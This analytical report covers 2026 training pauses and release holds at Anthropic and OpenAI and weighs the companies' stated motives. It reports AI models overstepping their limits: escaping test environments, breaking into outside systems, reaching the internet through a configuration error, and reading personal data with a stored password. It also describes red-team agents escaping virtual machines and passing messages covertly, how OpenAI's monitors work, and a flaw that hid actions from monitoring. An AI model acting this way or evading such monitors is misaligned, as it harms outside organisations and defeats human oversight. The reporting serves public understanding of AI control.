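On 30 November, in the essay that announced the delay to pretraining, Amodei said that Anthropic had also put off the general release of some new frontier models. The reason he gave for this second delay was different. The company first wanted better systems for detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* likewise reports that the existing safeguards were not strong enough. The hold has no fixed end and will last until Anthropic decides that its safeguards are good enough.

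Amodei described the effect as "costly delays", according to Scripps News. But Anthropic had a full range of recent products to sell. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Fable 5.2 was at the top of Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could wait a few weeks without selling a product worse than its rivals'. The cost will rise if a rival overtakes Fable 5.2 during the hold.

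The November hold is also much harder to check than the one on Mythos. In April Anthropic named Mythos, let dozens of organisations use it and published examples of what it had found, so outsiders could later judge when GLM-5.3 came close. Scripps News' account of the November hold does not name the withheld model. Without a name or test results, outsiders cannot tell when a competitor reaches the same level. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise.

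### Did restraint spread by example?

OpenAI placed limits on Astra five months after Project Glasswing began, and the two arrangements are similar. In April, Anthropic had invited other companies to join it in setting industry standards. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but there are at least two other possible explanations for the similarity.

Several companies' models became dangerous in the same way at about the same time. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had broken into the systems of at least one outside organisation, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Most of the break-ins happened during security tests. A company that has just made such a disclosure has its own reasons to be careful with its next model. OpenAI's safety policy had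 also included a critical level for cyber risk for years before Mythos, so OpenAI did not need another company's example to decide that Astra required special treatment.

By 1 July the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and had just kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days. After that, any American developer could see that voluntarily limiting hacking functions might do it less harm than a government order. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra could be a response to the risk of such an order as easily as to Anthropic's example.

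In mid-August, while OpenAI was tightening its practices, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic postponed its own releases only later in the autumn, which suggests that imitation of OpenAI was not a strong influence.

Anthropic's example may still have influenced the form of OpenAI's restrictions, since Anthropic had already shown that it could sell a guarded model to the public and the full version to vetted defenders. But this is also the obvious arrangement for a skill that helps both attackers and defenders, and the two companies could easily have arrived at it separately. Better evidence of imitation would be a company restricting a model well below the dangerous level because its rivals had restricted theirs, and none of the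 2026 cases clearly fits that description.

Neither the danger nor Anthropic's example was enough to make every developer hold back. Zhipu AI had seen that example, and its GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at exploiting flaws, but the company still let anyone download it. Zhipu was not under pressure from the American government, and it earns its reputation partly by giving models away.

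## Pauses in training and internal use in 2026

A company that withholds a finished model from customers can still train the next one and let its own engineers use both. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some training and internal use. OpenAI mostly did so after a model acted without permission. According to its chief executive, Anthropic made its largest postponement without any such incident.

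| Company | What it stopped | When | After an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees' use of a model built for long tasks | Disclosed in July, after limited use had resumed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, resumed job by job | Yes |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Evaluations from 23 July, RL environments for several weeks | Probably |
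| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Yes |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | No, according to Anthropic |

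### OpenAI's model for long tasks

In July OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped its employees from using a model that could work on a task for long periods, because the model had got around safeguards. In one instance the model found many stuck programs and issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

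OpenAI used these failures to write better tests and add controls, then gave some employees access again. It restored this access several weeks before it told the public, and reported no serious circumvention since. The first controls were deliberately strict, and the company later adjusted them because they interrupted harmless work too often.

Competitors could not have responded to this pause while it lasted, because they did not know about it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed some of the model's behaviour, which the company found only by letting people use the model in a limited way. The lesson OpenAI took from this counts against very long pauses, because a developer that stops all internal use avoids accidents but learns less about its model.

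### The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

In July a group of OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then examined each type of work separately. Some work resumed under the new controls, and some had to wait for further changes. OpenAI described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

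A second reason to slow down came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had written this rule in advance, but it also decided whether the rule applied.

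OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned RL run. During the two weeks, its staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test whether the safeguards worked and the models behaved as intended. OpenAI mentioned only RL when describing the two-week pause, so pretraining presumably continued.

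A significant number of Astra jobs were also still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. The order affects how much a pause achieves, because a company that stops all work equally also stops the research that the pause is meant to allow time for.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The length of that hold is uncertain because OpenAI's August post gave neither the date the hold began nor the original date for the run. The August post also described the two-week pause in the past tense but gave no start or end date.

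An unnamed source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, said that OpenAI's researchers were worried to find that the trouble had apparently lasted longer and spread further than they first believed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the fact that OpenAI kept adding restrictions after the two weeks were over.

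### Monitoring as a permanent slowdown

OpenAI's new monitoring may eventually cause more delay than the August pause did. Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored its internal coding agents and its main RL runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The new rules cover all RL training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and all use of Astra with tools.

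OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which check the model's tool use, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for data theft, destructive behaviour, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the run. Individual runs can therefore stop and start without any public announcement.

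Some of this depends on whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it is really doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that it sometimes does not. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

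OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not bill customers for it. With a fixed number of chips, the same work would proceed at 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its former speed, so OpenAI would lose two weeks in every 12.

That is an upper estimate, because the overhead applies only to running models, whereas RL also uses computing power to update them, and a company can buy more chips. Still, the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much a developer has slowed down, because a permanent overhead may go unnoticed even if it causes as much delay every three months as a short halt that attracts headlines.

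### The September halt

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error, reached the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and halted their internal use with tools. It lifted this halt on 1 October.

Press reports give different dates for the incident. An early Reuters story, published by KSL as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives 2 September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) and The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* give 20 September, and InfoCom attributes that date to OpenAI.

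OpenAI's own figures support the later date. OpenAI explained the restart in a 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement in that post that it had resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September. If the incident had happened on 2 September, OpenAI would have waited 18 days before stopping, which no report suggests. The earlier date is probably a misprint.

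OpenAI spent the 11 days trying to break its own defences. It gave teams of AI agents a large amount of computing power and told them to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The agents succeeded in several ways. Some escaped from the *virtual machines* (simulated computers) that separated them from the real hardware. Others passed messages without a network connection or a shared file. They changed what was in a processor's short-term memory and timed how long data took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

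The results also show a weakness in the August work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had cut connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for measurement, record-keeping and checking identities. The agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services", according to OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company had restarted its largest run only 23 days before the September incident. Either it resumed too early or it needed a more thorough search to find these flaws, and both explanations suggest that two weeks were not enough.

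When it resumed, OpenAI removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. The models now train on an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages, inside several layers of isolation. OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards, so outsiders cannot predict when the restriction will end.

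OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, which a more capable model might be able to use.

People who knew the work had warned that going offline would be hard. An OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously on X in September that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Almost every one of his posts drew five to ten replies telling him to disconnect the models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. InfoCom reported that he doubted the safety benefit was worth the burden for a company that did it alone.

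OpenAI chose a less disruptive approach, cutting its models off from the live internet and leaving its researchers where they were. It considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. That may prove right, but the company also sells agents that browse the live web for customers, and stored pages may not prepare them for everything they encounter. If so, the September incident will set OpenAI back long after the 11 days. Anthropic had also begun to limit internet access for its newest models, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

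By November OpenAI was presenting pauses as an ordinary part of its work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as ways of gaining time to meet the company's safety standards. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

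### Anthropic's summer halts

In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. But on 31 August it disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a company can switch off its riskiest RL environments (the sets of tasks and tools in which a model practises) while the rest of its training continues. But anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

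A difference between the companies' incidents may explain their responses. OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, but Axios reported that they had not technically escaped, because somebody had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic could therefore treat the incident as a test setup error and correct it without rethinking its training.

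The UK's AI Security Institute found a less clear contrast in its tests. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models, including trying to create false online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts weaken the idea that only OpenAI had reason to pause, but they do not alone establish which company had the safer model, because they also depend on the number of attempts and the model's ability.

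### The postponed pretraining run

Amodei said that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, which sets it apart from the other pauses. He announced the decision on 30 November, but the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

"Proactive" is a fair description of the immediate decision, but the summer's incidents had given every developer a reason to re-examine its safeguards, and Anthropic very likely considered them when planning its next model. Its stated reasons also partly differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI mainly wanted to prevent its models from escaping, while Anthropic also wanted to prevent thieves from stealing model weights.

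Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams responsible for RL, pretraining and running its models. It was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The transfers may slow the company's progress for longer than the pretraining delay does, because these employees may not return to their old teams in January.

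The company also began to require that its most sensitive models run only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and it was revising its RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was gradually replacing outside software with its own. The number of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how much safer the weights are, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

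Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei expects them to recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Developers test new methods on small models before a large run because mistakes at that scale waste little compute. Six more weeks of tests could give the January run a better design, so that it needs less correction later. The finished model might then arrive less than six weeks late, or six weeks late but more capable.

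In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Anthropic's direction but considers the steps far too small. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so they conclude that an international agreement is probably necessary. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, they would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

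Amodei disagrees about the goal. He calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants only to slow down enough to proceed safely. The dispute is largely about how hard it is to make a very capable model safe. Anthropic's six-week delay is a sensible length if a few months of security work are enough, but it can only serve as a signal if the problem takes many years to solve.

### The 14-day waiting period

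Under its second measure, the trial rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after the training of each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Employees can still use the model for security and safety research during that time, once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe for internal use.

Amodei describes the rule as a first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors without people. The wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it influences the next one. It also gives safety teams a short period when they have the best tool and capabilities researchers do not. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

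The rule restricts only the new model. Employees can presumably keep using the previous one, so research continues at about the same pace as before. The wait would hardly affect the company if the new model were only slightly better. If it were much better, the company would give up two weeks of much faster work, but caution would also be most useful then.

Tech Trenches, a blog by someone who works with coding agents every day, objects that Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. The two often overlap. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks makes the model both safer and better at those tasks. The blog compares the rule to written instructions that an agent can ignore, rather than a technical barrier that it cannot. Anthropic could meet part of this objection by blocking the relevant teams' access to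 the new model and letting an outsider inspect the access records.

### What outsiders could check

The dates of all these pauses come from the companies. No outside group has confirmed when OpenAI stopped or restarted a training run, or when Anthropic had originally planned to begin pretraining, though outsiders have some evidence about the incidents, the repairs and the safeguards.

The incidents are the best supported, because they involved other people's systems and any of the organisations notified could contradict a false account. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

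During the September security work, the agents testing OpenAI's defences found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Attackers could have used it to run their own code on other people's systems. After OpenAI reported the flaw, Brotli's developers released corrected versions and published a record of it. This is good evidence that OpenAI did the testing, although it could have done so without pausing anything.

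METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, directly examined the safeguards on OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and reported their findings on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

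That finding is relevant to OpenAI's decision to resume because the company relies on monitoring to catch whatever gets past its other barriers. It is also a strong argument for outside review, since OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed the problem. But METR and Redwood were reviewing whether the safeguards worked, so a favourable report would not have shown that training had stopped.

Anthropic may soon be easier to check. It promised in September to admit *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wrote in November that they had started work. An evaluator could probably see when pretraining begins, so Tech Trenches' claim that nobody outside will see that day may be too strong. Whether the public would hear about it depends on what evaluators are allowed to publish, and Anthropic had removed much of the most informative evidence from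 METR's account of its research that autumn.

### OpenAI's account of the cost

A few hours after Amodei published his essay on 30 November, OpenAI issued a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI often made safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards.

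The first claim is plausible, but the pause probably set OpenAI back only moderately. A model typically leads Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, and 11 days is a little over a fifth of that. OpenAI had started releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and could keep selling it, so any damage would appear later, in the date or quality of the models whose training the pause interrupted. The repairs, the monitoring and the move offline may well have set OpenAI back more than the 11 days did.

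The second claim reveals more about how rivals affect each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can keep holding back only if each learns fairly soon what the other is doing. OpenAI did not know what its competitors were doing, and they knew no more about OpenAI. Rivals could learn of OpenAI's July pause only after limited use had resumed, and of Anthropic's summer halts only at the end of August, so a company that wanted to match a rival's pause would often have been too late.

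Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards so that more cautious labs would not fall behind. They suggested *perplexity* as one possible basis. It measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI regards it as its closest approximation to a model's intelligence. They promised to publish OpenAI's progress on it, even though competitors could learn from the figures. Regular figures might let outsiders notice if a long pause had slowed the company down, though an 11-day halt would probably be too short to show up.

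## What the companies and their critics say about motives

Developers that hold back a model usually give a reason that reflects well on them, and their critics usually suspect a different one. The reasons given since 2019 fall into five kinds. If a stated reason is sincere, the slowdown should end when the circumstances it cites change, so readers can compare a company's later conduct with the reason it gave.

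| Stated reason | Main examples | What should end the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by others | GPT-2, Imagen, Voice Engine, Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra | Better safeguards, or an equally capable product from someone else |
| Loss of control | OpenAI's pauses from July to September 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra | Evidence that the developer can contain and monitor the model |
| Theft of model weights | Anthropic's postponed pretraining | Stronger security |
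| Speeding up competitors | Claude in 2022 | A rival's release of something similar |
| Legal or reputational exposure | Google's LaMDA | A lower risk of lawsuits or embarrassment, or a higher cost of waiting |

Some decisions belong in more than one row. Anthropic postponed pretraining to improve the model's alignment as well as its security, and poor alignment is a form of lost control. Preventing theft is itself a mixed motive, because thieves could misuse a stolen model and the weights are also among the company's most valuable property. Anthropic told investors that it also wanted to protect its intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

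Companies seldom publicly cite legal or reputational exposure as a reason for slowing down. Jeff Dean raised it at a Google staff meeting. Anthropic warned investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

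### One delay, two audiences

Anthropic described the risks of slowing down in its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. The version of 26 October 2026 has 335 pages, 94 of them about risks (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, Tech Trenches reports. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It added that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ..." (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*).

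Releasing a model late is also expensive. Anthropic said in the prospectus that new models drive customers' use of Claude and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported these statements from a draft a month earlier. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. A six-week delay is almost a quarter of that six-month period, although customers can keep buying the existing models in the meantime.

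The filing had presented the delay to investors as a threat to sales. Five weeks later, in his public essay, Amodei presented it as an example for the industry and one of several first steps towards the law he wanted. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the length of the delay had also changed from "more than a month" to at least six weeks, and the reasons now included alignment as well as security.

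The two documents were always likely to differ in this way, although Tech Trenches considers the contrast revealing. A company has legal reasons to list anything that might hurt its shares, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. An essay that calls for a law has the opposite slant. Both documents state that Anthropic put off the run and did so at least partly for security, so these are the most credible points. The evidence that alignment was a second reason is weaker, because press accounts of the prospectus mention only theft.

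The documents are harder to reconcile on the use of AI inside the company. In his essay, Amodei asks for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. He also concludes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The prospectus does warn, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, that using AI to speed up research may make capabilities advance faster than safety measures.

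These positions are compatible if a limit binds every competitor, because then nobody falls behind by obeying it. That would explain why Anthropic wants Congress to impose a longer wait on everyone than the one it is trying alone. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators by itself, but the rest of its plan for pacing AI has to cover the whole industry. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the company also told investors that making AI safer requires more powerful AI. A company that believes this has a reason to keep any slowdown short, even if it cares only about safety.

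### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had already challenged Anthropic's account of itself in October, with nine criticisms that thezvi reproduces. Four were about the company's speed. Calvin said it had its own chip design team, had deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on speeding up its own research, and said that Claude led 26% of its AI development tasks. Two others were about its safety policies. He said Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop alone, and had written a separate compliance framework with no binding rules for internal use.

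Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfigured test was to blame for its models' break-ins, but later walked the letter back. It also said that "you can't do safety from second place" and shared a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had been costly. Only one, the Mythos hold, was a delayed release. Four were political: support for California's AI safety law SB 53, support for export controls on chips, a public clash with the Department of War, and his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that the government should be able to block a model's release. Anthropic had also refused to sell to companies controlled from China, published long safety reports and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. It had made its biological safeguards so strict that they obstructed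 legitimate biologists, and some competitors used this as a selling point.

He said Calvin's first four points were ordinary business that predated his call to slow frontier AI development. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and agreed that the company could have handled the last three matters better.

thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that the nine decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, and he does not believe that any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the company's hand in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. That distinction matters because a decision shows little about a company's values if it had no real alternative.

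The decision not to release Mythos to everyone may have been partly forced. Amodei wrote that a general release would have been "much more economically rational", but the model could exploit flaws in every major operating system. Releasing it to everyone in February might have brought lawsuits, or an order like the one the government issued in June. The biological safeguards seem more voluntary, since competitors evidently sell models with looser ones.

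Amodei's list did not include the pretraining delay, which Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus five days later. If the company had already decided on the delay, he passed up an obvious chance to cite it against a prominent critic. That is slight evidence that Anthropic did not postpone the run for publicity, though he may have been unable to mention the delay before the filing.

### The case that it is marketing

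Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic repeatedly publishes warnings close to product launches and financing. Anthropic confidentially filed for its share offering on 1 June and published an argument for preserving the option to pause AI on 4 June. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also stresses this sequence. Amodei's first essay on pacing came ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anybody planned the timing.

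The autumn dates are weaker evidence than they look because Anthropic had so many events close together. Between 12 September and 30 November, it launched models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus and listed its shares. Of those 80 days, 69 were within 11 days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had about an 86% chance of falling as close to one as Amodei's two essays did. The three-day gap in June is harder to explain by chance, but it is a single case.

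A desire for publicity also cannot explain a slowdown that nobody hears about. Anthropic did not explain its 2022 hold on Claude until the hold was nearly over, and OpenAI disclosed its July pause only after it had begun to restore access.

Frightening people may not help sell shares. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing, and that small investors have "every reason to question that path" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)). Wang and Soni note that SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, used about 38 pages of its prospectus for risks, less than half as many as Anthropic.

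Other sceptics dismiss the warnings more broadly. President Trump called them "a hoax", Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia called them a "distraction", and Chinese state media described Anthropic's warnings as a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. Huang's company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle. After OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about the pace of AI as if somebody else set it. Ojha, by contrast, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming. These are mostly judgements of character and provide little evidence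 about any particular slowdown.

In *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, White quotes a passage that offers a more plausible view, arguing that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety justifications and that this belief excuses decisions which look cynical to outsiders. Seeking publicity is also compatible with sincerity in Amodei's own theory. His "race to the top" works only if recruits, customers and journalists notice what Anthropic does, much as OpenAI's release of GPT-2 could set a precedent only if people heard about it. Evidence that Anthropic wanted attention for its delay therefore does not rule out other reasons.

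### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. According to Tech Trenches, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. The many investment funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's essay, and other traders could buy in the morning hoping to sell to them later. The rise therefore may not mean that investors thought the delay harmless, or even good for the company.

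The rise would be hard to interpret even without the index buying. Investors had known about the pretraining delay since 26 October, so most of its effect on the price should have come earlier. The essay added the 14-day wait, the hold on some releases and a proposal for new laws, any of which could have moved the shares. Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed. A comparison with other technology shares that morning could remove the effect of the wider market, but it could not separate the effect of the essay from that of the index buying.

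### Chips, unfinished models and favourable rules

A shortage of computing power would be an embarrassing reason to delay a model, so a company might prefer to cite safety. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, Anthropic named failing to secure enough computing power as a major risk. Dwarkesh's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* had also discussed whether the company was buying too little computing power for the progress it expected.

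The dates fit this explanation. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expected SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, to deliver the last of the ordered capacity in December 2026. Anthropic would then pay about $3.1 billion a month. A pretraining run moved from November to January would start just after that capacity arrived.

No direct evidence connects a shortage of computing power to Anthropic's slowdown in pretraining. If pretraining takes as small a share of computing power as SemiAnalysis projects, Anthropic could probably have made room for it by cutting something else. If a shortage was the real reason, Anthropic would also have had to mislead investors in a legal document. A shortage may better explain the limited release of Mythos, whose high price suggests that it was expensive to run for many users. But it would not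 explain why Anthropic chose partners who maintain important software.

Critics can also say that a developer that delays a release is just finishing its product. An agent that exceeds its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, is both dangerous and a bad product, and the same repair may fix both problems. Even the company may be unable to say how much of the work during such a delay was for safety.

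A company that feared liability would behave much like one concerned about safety, particularly just before a share offering. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached live outside systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. According to NDTV, one of the models found a stored password, gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. A company lawyer would have been as likely as a safety researcher to recommend the halts that followed.

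Finally, critics suspect that a slowdown helps a leading company obtain rules that keep others out. Big Technology's 2025 profile, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, reports that some in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI and shut out competition. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just sold shares in an $81 billion offering can easily afford government tests, a resident evaluator and a 60-to-90-day wait. A new competitor would have to meet the same requirements with a fraction of the money.

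This is a serious objection, but the proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. A wait after each major advance would also most disadvantage whichever developer was ahead, which at the time was Anthropic. The draft bill that leaked in October looks more like a wish for light regulation than an attempt to shut out competitors. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

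### Four tests of motive

A company's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements are, but only if different motives would have led to different actions. The table applies four tests to a quiet hold, a halt after an incident and a delay that Anthropic called proactive.

| Test | Claude, 2022 to 2023 | OpenAI's September 2026 halt | Anthropic's postponed pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
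| Did the company bear a cost? | Yes, probably the lead in consumer AI | Yes, 11 days of training and lasting limits on internet access | Probably, but mostly in 2027 |
| Did restraint end when the stated problem was solved? | No, a rival's launch overtook the problem | Largely, after repairs and a move offline | Not yet known |
| Did it continue when a rival released? | For three and a half months | Yes | Not yet known |
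| Could outsiders check it? | No | The incident and one discovery, but not the dates | Perhaps, through embedded evaluators |

A commercial loss is evidence of a company's motive only if the company expected it. Anthropic could not have known in the summer of 2022 how large the market for chatbots would become, so the lead it lost may make its decision to wait look more selfless than it felt at the time. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* takes this doubt further, noting that Anthropic promised in 2023, when investors valued it at around $4 billion, to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, and removed the promise in February 2026. A loss also doesn't rule out a shortage of chips as the reason for a delay, because waiting for chips is expensive too.

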